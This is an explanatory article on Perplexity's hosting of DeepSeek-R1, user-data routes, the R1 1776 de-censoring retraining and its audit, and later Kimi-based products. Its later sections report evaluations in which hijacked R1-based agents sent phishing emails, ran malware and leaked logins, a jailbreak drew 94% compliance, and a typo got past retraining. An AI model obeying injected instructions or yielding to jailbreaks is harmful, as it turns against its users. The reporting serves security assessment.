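# Perplexity AI's hosting of DeepSeek-R1 and its use of Chinese models

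## How Perplexity hosted DeepSeek-R1, and what that meant for user data

Perplexity AI is a San Francisco company whose search engine retrieves web pages and has a large language model write an answer from them, with citations. Subscribers to its paid plan, Pro, can choose which model writes the answer. In January 2025 the choices included o1 from OpenAI and Claude 3.5 from Anthropic, both American companies, and late that month Perplexity added a Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1.

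DeepSeek is an AI developer based in Hangzhou. R1 is its reasoning model, trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. According to its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company started with its earlier model DeepSeek-V3-Base and applied reinforcement learning. In this method, the model attempts a problem many times, and training strengthens whatever led to the rewarded attempts. For mathematics and code, the rewards came from simple checks, such as whether the final answer was right or the program passed its tests. DeepSeek trained an experimental version using only this method, and its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. R1 itself went through further stages meant to make it readable and generally helpful. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January and described its performance as on a par with o1's (DeepSeek, 2025).

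Perplexity could run R1 on machines of its own choosing because DeepSeek had released the model's weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves. Anyone who has a model's weights can run it. OpenAI and Anthropic kept the weights of o1 and Claude private, but DeepSeek put R1's online under the MIT licence, a software licence that lets anyone copy, modify and sell what it covers. Models that people can download in this way are called open-weight. Many sources call R1 "open source", a looser term, since a model's training data can stay private even when its weights are public. The law firm Ropes & Gray noted at the time how little DeepSeek had disclosed about its data. Running downloaded weights on servers that one owns or rents is called self-hosting, and queries to a self-hosted model do not pass through its developer.

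### The launch and the alarm over DeepSeek's privacy policy

R1 became an option for Pro subscribers around 27 January 2025, the day when, according to Ropes & Gray, American technology stocks fell on reports that DeepSeek's app had topped Apple's download chart. MSPoweruser's *You can now try uncensored DeepSeek R1 via Perplexity* reports that Perplexity soon raised the limit for Pro users from 10 queries to 25, on the web and in its phone and Mac apps. Aravind Srinivas, Perplexity's chief executive, was delighted with the result and wrote about watching the model "think out loud" while it read hundreds of sources.

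Some people worried about how DeepSeek handled user data. Business Today's *‘None of your data goes to China’* (2025) describes a screenshot of DeepSeek's privacy policy that circulated on X with the caption "Does this worry you?" The highlighted passages allowed DeepSeek to keep personal data and user input on servers in China. Lithuania's data protection authority, the SDPI, also recommended caution with the app and warned that institutions in other countries might gain access to the data.

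The version of that policy in force at the launch, dated 5 December 2024, seems to have covered where the data was stored. Ropes & Gray cited its section on storage in January 2025, and the technology site BGR quoted its sentence about servers in China before the policy was updated that February. However, *DeepSeek and the China data question*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes the policy as leaving out the storage location until that update.

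### One query, three routes

If someone pastes a letter from their doctor into a chat window and asks R1 to explain it, where the letter goes depends on who hosts the model.

What a user types or uploads in DeepSeek's own app or on its website goes straight to the company in Hangzhou. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* lists prompts, uploaded files and chat history among the data DeepSeek may collect. DeepSeek's privacy policy of 14 February 2025 states that the company stores this data in China (DeepSeek, 2025), and the February 2026 version adds that it collects and processes the data there as well (DeepSeek, 2026). No European or American subsidiary is involved. IAPP describes the Chinese company as the sole controller, which in data protection law means the party that decides what happens to personal data and is accountable for it. Chinese law governs the terms of use, and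 Ropes & Gray point out that users would have to sue where DeepSeek has its registered office, without the pre-trial discovery that American litigants use to obtain evidence. European data protection law also applies to users in Europe. DeepSeek's policy sets out its legal grounds for processing their data, and by 2026 the company had appointed a representative for the EU and the UK, but the servers are still in China. DeepSeek may also use the data to improve its services, although by March 2026 it promised in its terms of use to remove identifying details first and offered a setting to opt out (DeepSeek, 2026).

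The letter can also reach DeepSeek through another company. A firm can offer R1 in its product without downloading the model. Its program can send each question to DeepSeek's API, an interface through which software queries a model on someone else's servers, and show the reply under the firm's own brand. DeepSeek's *Open Platform Terms of Service* (2025) treats that firm as the controller. The firm must tell its users how it handles their data, and it needs their consent or another legal basis for passing the processing on to DeepSeek. DeepSeek's privacy policy does not cover those users. Mainland Chinese law governs the firm's contract with DeepSeek, while the letter's owner has a contract only with the firm. The terms don't specify where data is stored, but DeepSeek locates its servers in China, and Perplexity's help page treats use of the API as sending data there. It is therefore sensible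 to assume that the letter ends up in China, and its owner may never have seen DeepSeek's name.

When a Pro subscriber picks R1, Perplexity combines the subscriber's prompt with the web pages it has found and sends them to a server holding a copy of R1's weights. The server returns the answer, and none of this data goes to DeepSeek. Ropes & Gray notes that someone who runs a local copy neither shares data with DeepSeek nor has to accept the terms of its online services. The MIT licence still applies, but it deals with copying software and has no clause about users' data. Perplexity's terms and American law govern the subscriber's use of the service, as does European data protection law for subscribers in Europe. Perplexity stores the prompt with the rest of its data, quite possibly on a cloud company's machines.

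### Why the weights do not report back

Search Engine Journal's *Perplexity AI Deploys Chinese DeepSeek AI Model* correctly says that a self-hosted model does not "phone home", but does not explain why. The article was responding to LinkedIn commenters who suspected that a Chinese model would send data back to China wherever it ran.

DeepSeek publishes its weights in safetensors, a file format that holds arrays of numbers and no program code. To generate a reply, an operator needs separate software that loads the weights, converts the user's text into numbers, and runs a long series of multiplications and additions to produce one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. None of this arithmetic opens a network connection. Only the surrounding software, which the operator chooses, can do that.

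DeepSeek's download page carries a "custom code" label because some program code comes with the weights. *DeepSeek R1*, a guide from the makers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, gives launch commands that include a setting that permits such code to run. Code can in principle open a connection, but the risk lies in careless operation rather than in the weights, since anyone can read the code before running it and an operator can also put the servers on a network with no internet access.

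### What Perplexity claimed, and what anyone can check

Srinivas answered the critics on X and LinkedIn. He wrote that all use of DeepSeek in Perplexity went through models "hosted in data centers in the USA and Europe" and added, "None of your data goes to China." Gomez makes a narrower claim in Perplexity's help page, *About the R1 model used for Pro Search on Perplexity*, writing that the company runs the model "exclusively in secure data centers located in the United States" and that all processing for its users happens on US territory. An MSPoweruser article included both versions, with "US-hosted" in the headline and Srinivas's "USA and Europe" near the end.

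The two statements cannot both be true of the same moment. The help page has no exact date, so Perplexity may have moved the model between the two statements, or Srinivas may have been speaking imprecisely. Neither he nor Gomez explains the discrepancy. It hardly matters to someone worried about China, but it would matter to a German firm that has promised to keep client data inside the EU, or to an American contractor that has promised to keep it inside the United States.

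Neither statement cites an outside audit, and the press reports of the launch mention none. Users cannot check for themselves, because their browsers connect to Perplexity and they cannot see which machine produced the answer. Perplexity's claim therefore rests on its word, though circumstantial evidence makes it believable. The weights were free to download, and Perplexity already knew how to run such models. The chip maker NVIDIA describes how, before R1 existed, Perplexity saved $600,000 a year by moving work from outside APIs to open models on servers rented from Amazon. Other American companies were also offering R1 within days. In Search Engine Journal's *You.com Deploys USA-Hosted DeepSeek AI Model*, the chief executive of You.com, a rival search company, gives nearly the same assurance as Srinivas, that the company does not use the official API and that the servers are in the US.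 Microsoft added R1 to its Azure cloud catalogue on 29 January (*DeepSeek R1 is now available on Azure AI Foundry and GitHub*, 2025).

Even if Perplexity's account is true, the company still receives the doctor's letter. According to Michigan Public's *International regulators probe how DeepSeek is using data* (2025), Perplexity, ChatGPT and Claude collect about as much data from their users as DeepSeek does. Self-hosting changes who holds the data and which law applies, but not how much is collected. On the help page, Gomez tells users that they can opt out of "AI data collection" in their settings, which implies that collection is on by default. Users cannot turn R1 off, but they can choose o1 instead. Perplexity makes a stronger promise to customers on its business plan, Enterprise Pro, that it will never collect their data from R1 or any other model. The doctor's letter is therefore safest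 from Perplexity in an employer's Enterprise account.

### How much hardware R1 needs

Self-hosting keeps data away from DeepSeek, but not every company does it, in large part because of the model's size. R1 has 671 billion parameters, or weights. To answer at a usable speed, a server has to hold them in the fast memory attached to its AI chips. They take up 671 gigabytes at 8 bits (one byte) per parameter, and 1,342 gigabytes at 16 bits.

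A common AI server in early 2025 had eight NVIDIA H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or 640 gigabytes in total. Even at one byte per parameter, R1's weights need 671 gigabytes, 31 more than the server has. *How multi-node inference works for massive LLMs like DeepSeek-R1*, from Baseten, a company that sells model hosting, puts the working space for users' conversations at hundreds of gigabytes more. Baseten's solution is to join two servers, which gives 1,280 gigabytes and leaves 609 free after loading the 8-bit weights.

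| Bits per parameter | Memory for the weights | Servers with eight 80 GB chips |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,342 GB | 3 |
| 8 | 671 GB | 2 |
| 4 | about 336 GB | 1, going by memory alone |

The table shows why companies quantize, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. This rounds the weights, and if the rounding is too coarse, the answers get worse. DeepSeek had already reduced precision to some extent. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes training R1's parent model largely in 8-bit arithmetic, and the official R1 download is in 8-bit form, although Hugging Face's *DeepSeek R1 bf16* offers a 16-bit copy. (The download page lists 685 billion parameters instead of 671 billion. The research firm SemiAnalysis traces the other 14 billion to an add-on module that predicts several tokens at once.) Newer chips with more memory also help. The vLLM guide calls for a single server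 with eight of NVIDIA's H200 chips at 8 bits, or four of its B200 chips for a 4-bit version.

R1 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means its network consists of many sub-networks, or "experts", and each token passes through only a few of them. About 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters, or some 5.5%, are active for any one token. This saves a great deal of computation, but it doesn't reduce the memory a busy service needs. According to Baseten, a server handles many users' requests together, and each may use different experts, so all of the experts have to be loaded.

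DeepSeek's V3 report assumes that renting an H800, a close relative of the H100, costs $2 an hour. At that rate, running one copy of R1 on sixteen chips costs $32 an hour, or about $280,000 a year. DeepSeek's API charged $2.19 per million output tokens at launch. Ignoring the smaller charge for input, a company would have to generate about 14.6 million tokens an hour, or some 4,000 a second, before hosting its own copy became cheaper than using the API. This is a rough estimate, since rents vary and it leaves out staff costs. A large search company can hope to reach that volume, but a small firm drawn to R1 by its price would find the API much cheaper, and using the API sends its users' text to DeepSeek.

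### What the location of the servers leaves open

People often conflate different worries about Chinese models. Perplexity's self-hosting of R1 addresses one of them, where user data goes, provided that Perplexity is telling the truth about how it hosts the model.

Running R1 in an American data centre rather than in Hangzhou does not change its answers, because its behaviour depends on the weights DeepSeek trained. In one stage of training, described in the paper *DeepSeek-R1*, the company used 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe under predefined guidelines. Journalists at The Register, quoted by Search Engine Journal, downloaded versions of R1 and asked about the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989. The model refused to discuss it, although no Chinese server was involved. Srinivas maintained that the R1 on Perplexity was uncensored, and in February Perplexity released a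 retrained version, R1 1776.

Self-hosting also reduces dependence on a foreign supplier a little. DeepSeek cannot take back weights that Perplexity has already downloaded, and a company running its own copy is unaffected when the developer runs short of machines. *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling its Kimi K3 model because demand had overwhelmed its computers. But R1 will age, and a company that has built its products around Chinese models needs someone to keep publishing new ones and its own government to keep allowing them. *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans on Chinese open source* (Feng, 2026) reports that by July 2026 people in Silicon Valley were openly debating whether the United States should ban Chinese models.

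## How Perplexity tried to remove Chinese censorship from R1

Search Engine Journal reports that in late January 2025 Srinivas posted on X a screenshot of an uncensored answer to support his claim that the R1 on Perplexity was uncensored. But the blogger onut (2025), in *Perplexity using US hosting for DeepSeek R1*, linked to a ZDNET article whose headline described the same service as free of the security risk but "still censored". Perplexity more or less conceded the point three weeks later, on 18 February, when it released R1 1776, a version of R1 that it had post-trained (trained further) to change how it answered. 1776 is the year of the American Declaration of Independence. Perplexity's *R1 1776*, the model's download page, gives the aim as removing Chinese Communist Party (CCP) censorship. In a LinkedIn post quoted in Sherwood News' *Perplexity claims to have purged Chinese censorship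 and propaganda*, Srinivas listed some questions "where we remove the censorship", including "Who is Xi Jinping?"

He may have had DeepSeek's own service in mind in January. DeepSeek can put filters around its model that don't apply when someone else runs the weights. Axios' *How DeepSeek and ChatGPT differed in our hands-on test* (2025) found the version hosted in China less likely to give answers that might offend the Chinese government. But a lot of censorship is in the weights themselves. The Register's journalists found it in downloaded copies, and CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment* summarises a study called R1dacted that also found it in locally run weights.

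Perplexity's search engine may have helped too. R1 on Perplexity read web pages before it answered, and a page about the Tiananmen Square massacre would have given it something to summarise. *Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project report by Colville, Yang and colleagues, describes a similar effect with Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. Without web access, the model repeated official positions on religious freedom and Taiwan's democracy. Moonshot's own chatbot, which could search the web, gave balanced answers on both. Colville and colleagues think web access probably explains the difference, although Moonshot had also given the chatbot extra training. A screenshot of one good answer from a search product is therefore weak evidence about the underlying model.

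### From 300 topics to a retrained model

Perplexity's standard example was a question an investor might ask about how Taiwan's independence would affect Nvidia's share price. eWeek reports that R1 made no financial prediction and restated China's claim to Taiwan. Such answers are a product failure as well as a political problem, and Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* mentions finance as a use for which they made R1 less helpful.

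To fix this, Perplexity first had human experts identify about 300 topics that the CCP is known to censor. It then built a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to recognise questions on those topics in many languages. The classifier had to catch questions like the investor's, which is ostensibly about a share price but implicitly about Taiwan's status. Perplexity ran it over questions from its own users and kept the ones flagged with high confidence. It used only questions from users who had explicitly given permission, and it threw out any containing personally identifiable information, according to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. That left 40,000 prompts.

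Getting good answers was harder than collecting the prompts. Each prompt needed a factual answer and a sensible chain of reasoning leading to it, because people use R1 for its reasoning, and training it on bare answers could have taught it to skip that step. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* reports that Perplexity called finding such answers one of its biggest challenges and did not disclose where they came from. Their source matters because R1 1776 learned what to say about Taiwan or Xinjiang from those 40,000 answers. If another company's model wrote them, R1 1776 has probably inherited some of that model's slant.

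Perplexity then trained R1 on the prompt-answer pairs using NeMo 2.0, Nvidia's software for training models, according to TestingCatalog's *Perplexity AI unlocks R1 1776 for developers with open source release*. In this kind of training, the software computes the probability the model assigns to each next token of the prepared answer, then adjusts the weights slightly to raise it. After enough examples, a question about Taiwan tends to produce an analysis instead of a slogan. The old response becomes improbable, but the training doesn't guarantee that it is gone.

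R1 1776 addressed the investor's question with a detailed analysis, which included the possibility that China would retaliate against companies like Nvidia with export bans, tariffs or cyberattacks. The forecast may or may not be good.

### What Perplexity tested

To check the result, Perplexity put together more than 1,000 test questions in several languages. Human annotators and language models acting as judges then rated how often each model evaded a question or gave an overly sanitised reply. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* gives the figures from Perplexity's chart:

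| Model | Sensitive questions censored |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 85% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | about 73% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 5% |
| o3-mini | about 1% |
| GPT-4o | 0% |
| R1 1776 | 0% |

The figure for R1 is hard to square with Srinivas's assurance in January, even allowing for some help from web search.

Perplexity also wanted to show that the retraining had not weakened R1's other abilities. The retrained model, R1 1776, and the original scored within a few tenths of a percentage point of each other on three of four public benchmarks of language and mathematics. On the fourth, AIME 2024, R1 1776 scored 79.8% and the original 80.96%. That competition has 30 problems, so the gap equals about a third of one problem, and Perplexity's claim that the model kept its reasoning ability looks fair.

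The censorship result is also impressive, within limits. By a rule of thumb that divides three by the number of trials, zero failures in 1,000 questions is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3% on questions of the same kind. The main limitation is that Perplexity wrote its test around topics it already knew to be censored, so the test could not reveal problems nobody had thought of. CEIAS describes a 2025 study that found CCP slogans in R1's answers about culture and tourism, which few people would put on a list of forbidden subjects.

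The judges were also looking for evasion, so a fluent answer that got facts wrong or left out inconvenient ones could pass. Colville and colleagues argue that much Chinese information control works this way. The authorities withhold some information, but they also curate what people see, for instance by playing down criticism and putting official achievements first. Colville and colleagues tested models from ten companies, some Chinese and some built by others on Chinese models, and found none completely free of this. None of the "de-censoring" attempts they examined had removed it entirely.

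One of their cases shows that a small change in wording can get past a model's retraining. NurAI, a Malaysian chatbot built on DeepSeek-V3, gave balanced information in English about the history of Taiwan "as its own country". When the researchers misspelled "its" as "it's", NurAI replied that Taiwan had been an inalienable part of China since ancient times. The study was qualitative. The researchers put each question to a model about three times, and their case studies cover Qwen, Kimi and NurAI rather than R1 1776. The NurAI result is a reason to test R1 1776 with typos and unusual phrasing, but Perplexity has published no such test.

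### The version that people actually used

The most damaging evidence about R1 1776 concerns a step Perplexity took after the retraining. Alongside the full model, Perplexity had released a smaller, 70-billion-parameter version, based on a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. The *Perplexity AI* page of UMass Unity, a university computing cluster, lists the smaller model as downloaded on 26 February 2025. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) audited this model. The paper's method gets a model to name subjects it avoids, uses those to find related ones, and then checks with ordinary requests whether the model actually refuses them.

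The audit covered two copies of the model, one with the 16-bit weights Perplexity published and one quantized to 8 bits to save memory. The 8-bit copy refused ten clusters of politically sensitive topics, including human rights, the Chinese political system, and Taiwan, Hong Kong, Tibet and Xinjiang, while the 16-bit copy refused none of the ten. When asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, the 16-bit copy described the protests and the 8-bit copy apologised and said it could not answer.

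When asked about Tiananmen, the 8-bit copy of R1 1776 also stopped reasoning as soon as it started. Rager and colleagues found the same pattern in 96% of the refusals in a sample of responses from DeepSeek's own 70-billion-parameter model, so the retraining seemed to have lost its effect in the 8-bit copy.

They noticed similar censorship in Perplexity's official API. A Perplexity engineer confirmed to them that the API was running the quantized version, while the company had evaluated the unquantized one during development. Perplexity had fixed this by 8 April 2025. R1 1776 came out on 18 February, so developers who paid for an uncensored model may have received a censored one for up to seven weeks.

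Rager and colleagues did not establish why this happened, but rounding during quantization is a plausible explanation. Post-training usually changes each weight only a little. If it moves a weight from 0.500 to 0.503, and the quantized format can only store steps of 0.01, both values round to 0.50 and the change disappears. If that happens to enough of the weights, the model drifts back towards its earlier behaviour. Its skill at mathematics comes from much longer training and would be far less fragile, so ordinary benchmark scores might not reveal the problem.

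Perplexity tested the 16-bit weights but served customers a version with different weights, so its score of zero may have been accurate for the first and still not hold for the second. The same problem affects anyone who downloads one of the 12 quantized copies listed on R1 1776's download page.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, has since taken some care over quantization. For NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), it tested the 8-bit version of the Chinese model because the developer seemed to be serving that version to users. CAISI also reproduced the developer's science and mathematics scores to make sure that quantization had not done much harm. This is a sensible check, but it would not detect whether a model had started refusing to discuss Tiananmen again.

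The audit measured refusals but not slant, and it covered only the 70-billion-parameter version rather than the full model. "Uncensored" never meant that R1 1776 would answer every request, and the 8-bit copy refused those about weapons and fraud, much as American models do.

### Problems outside politics

R1's political answers are the best-known behavior that stays with its weights wherever the model is hosted, but researchers have found others. In September 2025, CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. It tested R1, its May update R1-0528, and V3.1 against OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4.

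Some of the tests concerned agents, which are models that can use tools such as email. An attacker can try to hijack an agent by hiding instructions in something it reads, so that it follows them instead of its user's. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than those built on leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over login details. CAISI also tried jailbreaking, which means wording a harmful request to get around the model's safety training. With a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, so the January R1 presumably did no better.

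The hijacking result matters for Perplexity because its models read web pages written by strangers. If a model has no tools and only writes answers, it can't send anyone's passwords anywhere, so the danger is mostly a misleading answer. A company that hosts R1 can also add its own filters.

CAISI found that the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many misleading CCP narratives as the American ones, but the absolute rates were fairly low. In one dataset, V3.1 echoed such narratives in 5% of its English responses and 12% of its Chinese ones, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

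In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford objects that outsiders can't reproduce some of CAISI's results because the benchmarks are private, and that CAISI never tested American models for American bias. Both are fair criticisms of a government agency judging a foreign rival's products. Hartford is wrong that CAISI left out other open models, since it tested gpt-oss. The gaps in the security tests are also too large for the choice of benchmarks to explain easily.

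### Political words and faulty code

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike, tested whether political words affect the code R1 writes. CrowdStrike's researchers ran the full R1 weights directly, without DeepSeek's app or API, so outside filters could not influence the results. They wrote 50 coding tasks and combined each with 121 unrelated descriptions of who the code was for, such as a financial institution or a group run by Uyghurs. They tried each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model.

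When the prompt had no such description, 19% of R1's programs were vulnerable to attack. That was a respectable result; Lawfare gives 16% for a Western open model. When the researchers told R1 that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2%. This is an increase of about eight percentage points, or 43%, though CrowdStrike calls it almost 50%.

Each description had 250 attempts, so 27.2% means about 68 faulty programs, compared with 48 at the baseline rate. Among 121 descriptions, a few would do this badly by chance, and headline examples are rarely typical. But CrowdStrike reports statistically significant effects for mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, and chance is unlikely to explain that pattern. Another language model judged the code. In a sample of 85 responses, it agreed with a human on whether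 the code was vulnerable 91% of the time, which is good, but the 9% disagreement is not negligible next to an effect of eight points.

In CrowdStrike's tests, R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, while Western models almost always wrote it. R1 often planned the program in detail in its reasoning, then answered that it could not help. CrowdStrike was running only the model's weights, so the refusals must have come from DeepSeek's training.

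CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek made R1 write unsafe code on purpose. It suggests that training the model to follow the party line may have taught it to associate certain names with bad things, and that these associations affected its code. CrowdStrike did not test this explanation and gives no results for R1 1776. Perplexity's evaluation did not cover code security either, so it is unclear whether retraining on 40,000 political questions fixed the problem or left the model willing to discuss Tibet but still writing less secure code when a prompt mentions it.

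### Censorship in newer Chinese models

R1 1776 corrected only the original R1, and DeepSeek kept releasing new versions. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) found that R1-0528 followed the official line more closely than the first R1, which had at least tried to match the depth of ChatGPT's answers where it could. A company that wanted the better model without the official line would have had to repeat the retraining.

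Language also makes a large difference. In late 2025, CAISI measured the share of CCP talking points that various models agreed with. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* puts Moonshot's model at about 26% in Chinese, level with R1-0528, but only 7% in English and less in Spanish and Arabic. Someone who tried Kimi only in English could easily conclude that it had little censorship to remove. These scores are not comparable with those from September because CAISI had expanded its set of questions.

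CAISI's 2026 reports are less useful on censorship. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, published in May, covers capability and cost but has no censorship score, and neither does the July assessment of GLM-5.2. The July assessment did find that none of the publicly available attacks CAISI tried hijacked GLM-5.2, although attacks that CAISI developed specially worked on it sooner than on closed American models. Evidently, not every Chinese model has to share R1's weakness to hijacking.

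## From Sonar Reasoning to Kimi: products built on Chinese models

On 29 January 2025, about two days after R1 became an option for Pro subscribers, Perplexity released Sonar Reasoning, a product for other companies that combined R1 with Perplexity's web search. It joined Sonar, a family of search-connected models that developers use through an API, and let them use both R1 and the search without running either themselves.

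A travel company, for instance, could use Sonar Reasoning to tell customers whether they need a visa. The company's program sends the question to Perplexity, which searches the web and passes the question and the pages it finds to a model based on R1. The model writes its reasoning and then an answer with citations, and Perplexity returns the text to the program. If Perplexity hosts this model the way it said it hosted R1 for subscribers, the question never reaches DeepSeek.

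Little is known about how much Perplexity changed R1 for this product. LLM Reference's *Sonar Reasoning*, a catalogue page, lists the model as fine-tuned (post-trained) and its weights as unreleased, which DeepSeek's MIT licence permits. Perplexity never disclosed what it trained the model on or how. Sonar Reasoning came out three weeks before R1 1776, so the retraining that produced R1 1776 cannot have shaped Sonar Reasoning's early answers. It is unclear whether Perplexity later moved the retrained weights into Sonar. In April 2025 LlamaIndex, which makes software for connecting programs to models, listed R1 1776 as a separate model that did not use Perplexity's search.

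### What a thousand questions cost

At launch, Sonar Reasoning had a context window of 127,000 tokens, the most text the model could consider at once. Perplexity charged $1 per million input tokens, $5 per million output tokens and $5 per thousand requests. Suppose the travel company sends a thousand questions, each with 500 tokens of input and 1,500 of output. The input costs $0.50, the output $7.50 and the requests $5, for a total of $13, or 1.3 cents a question.

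Output is the largest item on the bill, and reasoning models produce a lot of it. If reasoning raised the average output to 4,000 tokens, the bill would rise to $25.50. DeepSeek would have charged about $3.29 through its own API for the original 1.5 million output tokens, less than half of Perplexity's $7.50. The difference had to cover hosting outside China, whatever adaptation Perplexity did, and its profit.

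A more expensive version, Sonar Reasoning Pro, followed within weeks. OpenRouter's *Perplexity* (2025), a reseller's listing from 7 March, gives its price as $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens, plus the same $5 per thousand searches. The travel company would pay $18 for the same thousand questions. The gap was probably wider in practice, since Pro searches more sources and reasons for longer, according to Vercel, another reseller, and longer reasoning produces more output. LLM Reference reports that Perplexity removed the cheaper version from its API in December 2025 and named Pro as its successor.

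OpenRouter described Pro as "powered by DeepSeek R1". But resellers list image input as a feature, and R1 handles only text. Perplexity may have added a second model to read images for R1, or it may have replaced R1 while resellers kept the old description, or the listings may be wrong. It is therefore unclear whether Pro still runs on R1, which is a problem for developers whose customers refuse to use Chinese models.

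### The Kimi models that subscribers can choose

Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 on 11 July 2025. In a post on X quoted by the newsletter thezvi, Srinivas wrote that Kimi was doing well in Perplexity's internal tests and that the company would likely start post-training it "pretty soon". By 14 July, KrASIA's *Perplexity AI taps Kimi K2 for model training* (2025) had reported, without the "likely", that Perplexity would use the model. Perplexity doesn't seem to have announced any results from the plan. It instead offered subscribers Moonshot's models under their original names.

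Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model, appeared briefly in Perplexity's menu on 11 November 2025, according to TestingCatalog. Ten days later Perplexity made it available, along with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, to subscribers on Pro and the more expensive Max plan, as LatestLY reported from the company's X account. Kimi K2.5 was on the menu by early February 2026. In April Perplexity (2026) announced Kimi K2.6 for Pro and Max subscribers. Maxim AI's *kimi-k3*, a page in a software vendor's catalogue, lists Kimi K3 under Perplexity, but this is weaker evidence than an announcement from Perplexity.

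The hosting of these models is less well documented than R1's. ChatGPT to Notion (2026), a small third-party blog, reports that Perplexity runs K2.5 on its own systems in the United States. Sacra, an investment research firm, reports that Perplexity accesses both R1 and Kimi through Microsoft's Azure cloud, under a three-year, $750 million partnership signed in January 2026. Both could be right, since Perplexity could run its own copy of Kimi on rented Azure machines. It could also send questions to a copy that Microsoft operates. Moonshot would not receive users' questions in either case, but Microsoft would process them in the second, which a business would need to know if it has to tell its clients who handles their data.

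Kimi's licence is also stricter than R1's. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI models, quotes a clause that Moonshot added to the MIT licence for K2. It requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to prominently display the name "Kimi K2". Perplexity could sell an adapted R1 as Sonar Reasoning without putting DeepSeek's name on the product, but a similar product built on K2 would have to display the model's name once it passed either threshold.

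### Running one model on many chips

Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters, about 50% more than R1. At one byte per parameter, it would still fit on two servers with eight 80-gigabyte chips each. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Willison puts its download at 1.56 terabytes, or about 4.5 bits per parameter. Even at that precision, it would need three such servers.

Those are minimums. LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes running K2 on 128 chips. Like R1, K2 is a mixture-of-experts model. It has 384 experts and 32 billion active parameters. Spreading the experts over more chips leaves each chip more memory for users' conversations and lets each expert process more tokens at a time.

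The drawback is communication between chips. In each layer of DeepSeek-V3 that has experts, the model sends a token to eight of them, which may be on chips in different servers. The chip handling the token has to send out copies, wait for the experts to process them, and collect the results before the next layer can begin. V3 has 58 such layers with two exchanges each, so one pass through the model involves 116 exchanges, one after another. If each takes half a millisecond longer than it should, the pass takes 58 milliseconds longer, and expensive chips sit idle for much of that time.

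Each copy is small, at roughly 7 kilobytes, and most of the trouble comes from starting and confirming so many transfers. In *fabric-lib*, four Perplexity engineers (Licker, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured network links rated at 400 gigabits per second. With messages of the size this work typically needs, the links carried 116 gigabits per second on NVIDIA's network cards and 54 on Amazon's.

DeepSeek had already published DeepEP, fast software for these exchanges, but it relies on a feature of NVIDIA's network cards that lets an AI chip start a transfer by itself. Perplexity rented servers in Amazon's cloud, which uses Amazon's own network hardware, and that hardware can deliver messages out of order. Perplexity's earlier software ran on both kinds of network but was very slow on Amazon's.

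The new software, fabric-lib, requires every message to arrive, but not in any particular order. The receiving machine counts the messages and begins work when the count reaches the expected total. An ordinary processor starts the transfers instead of the AI chip, which takes slightly longer. To make up for the delay, fabric-lib packs tokens bound for the same chip into one or two large transfers. It also sends a first batch of tokens while the chips are still exchanging counts of how many to expect.

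Licker and colleagues then measured how fast DeepSeek-V3 wrote its answers on 64 chips. The figures are tokens per second for each request:

| Requests per chip | Amazon network, earlier software | Amazon network, fabric-lib | NVIDIA network, DeepEP | NVIDIA network, fabric-lib |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21.0 | 66.8 | 73.8 | 78.4 |
| 8 | 11.6 | 56.5 | 65.8 | 67.7 |
| 32 | 4.9 | 32.0 | 36.3 | 36.1 |

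On Amazon's network with 32 requests per chip, a 1,500-token answer would have taken about five minutes with the earlier software and takes 47 seconds with fabric-lib. On NVIDIA's network the gain over DeepEP is slight, and DeepEP is still faster at reading long prompts. The main benefit of fabric-lib is that Perplexity can rent from either kind of cloud. (The two clusters also used different AI chips, so the table does not give a clean comparison of the networks.)

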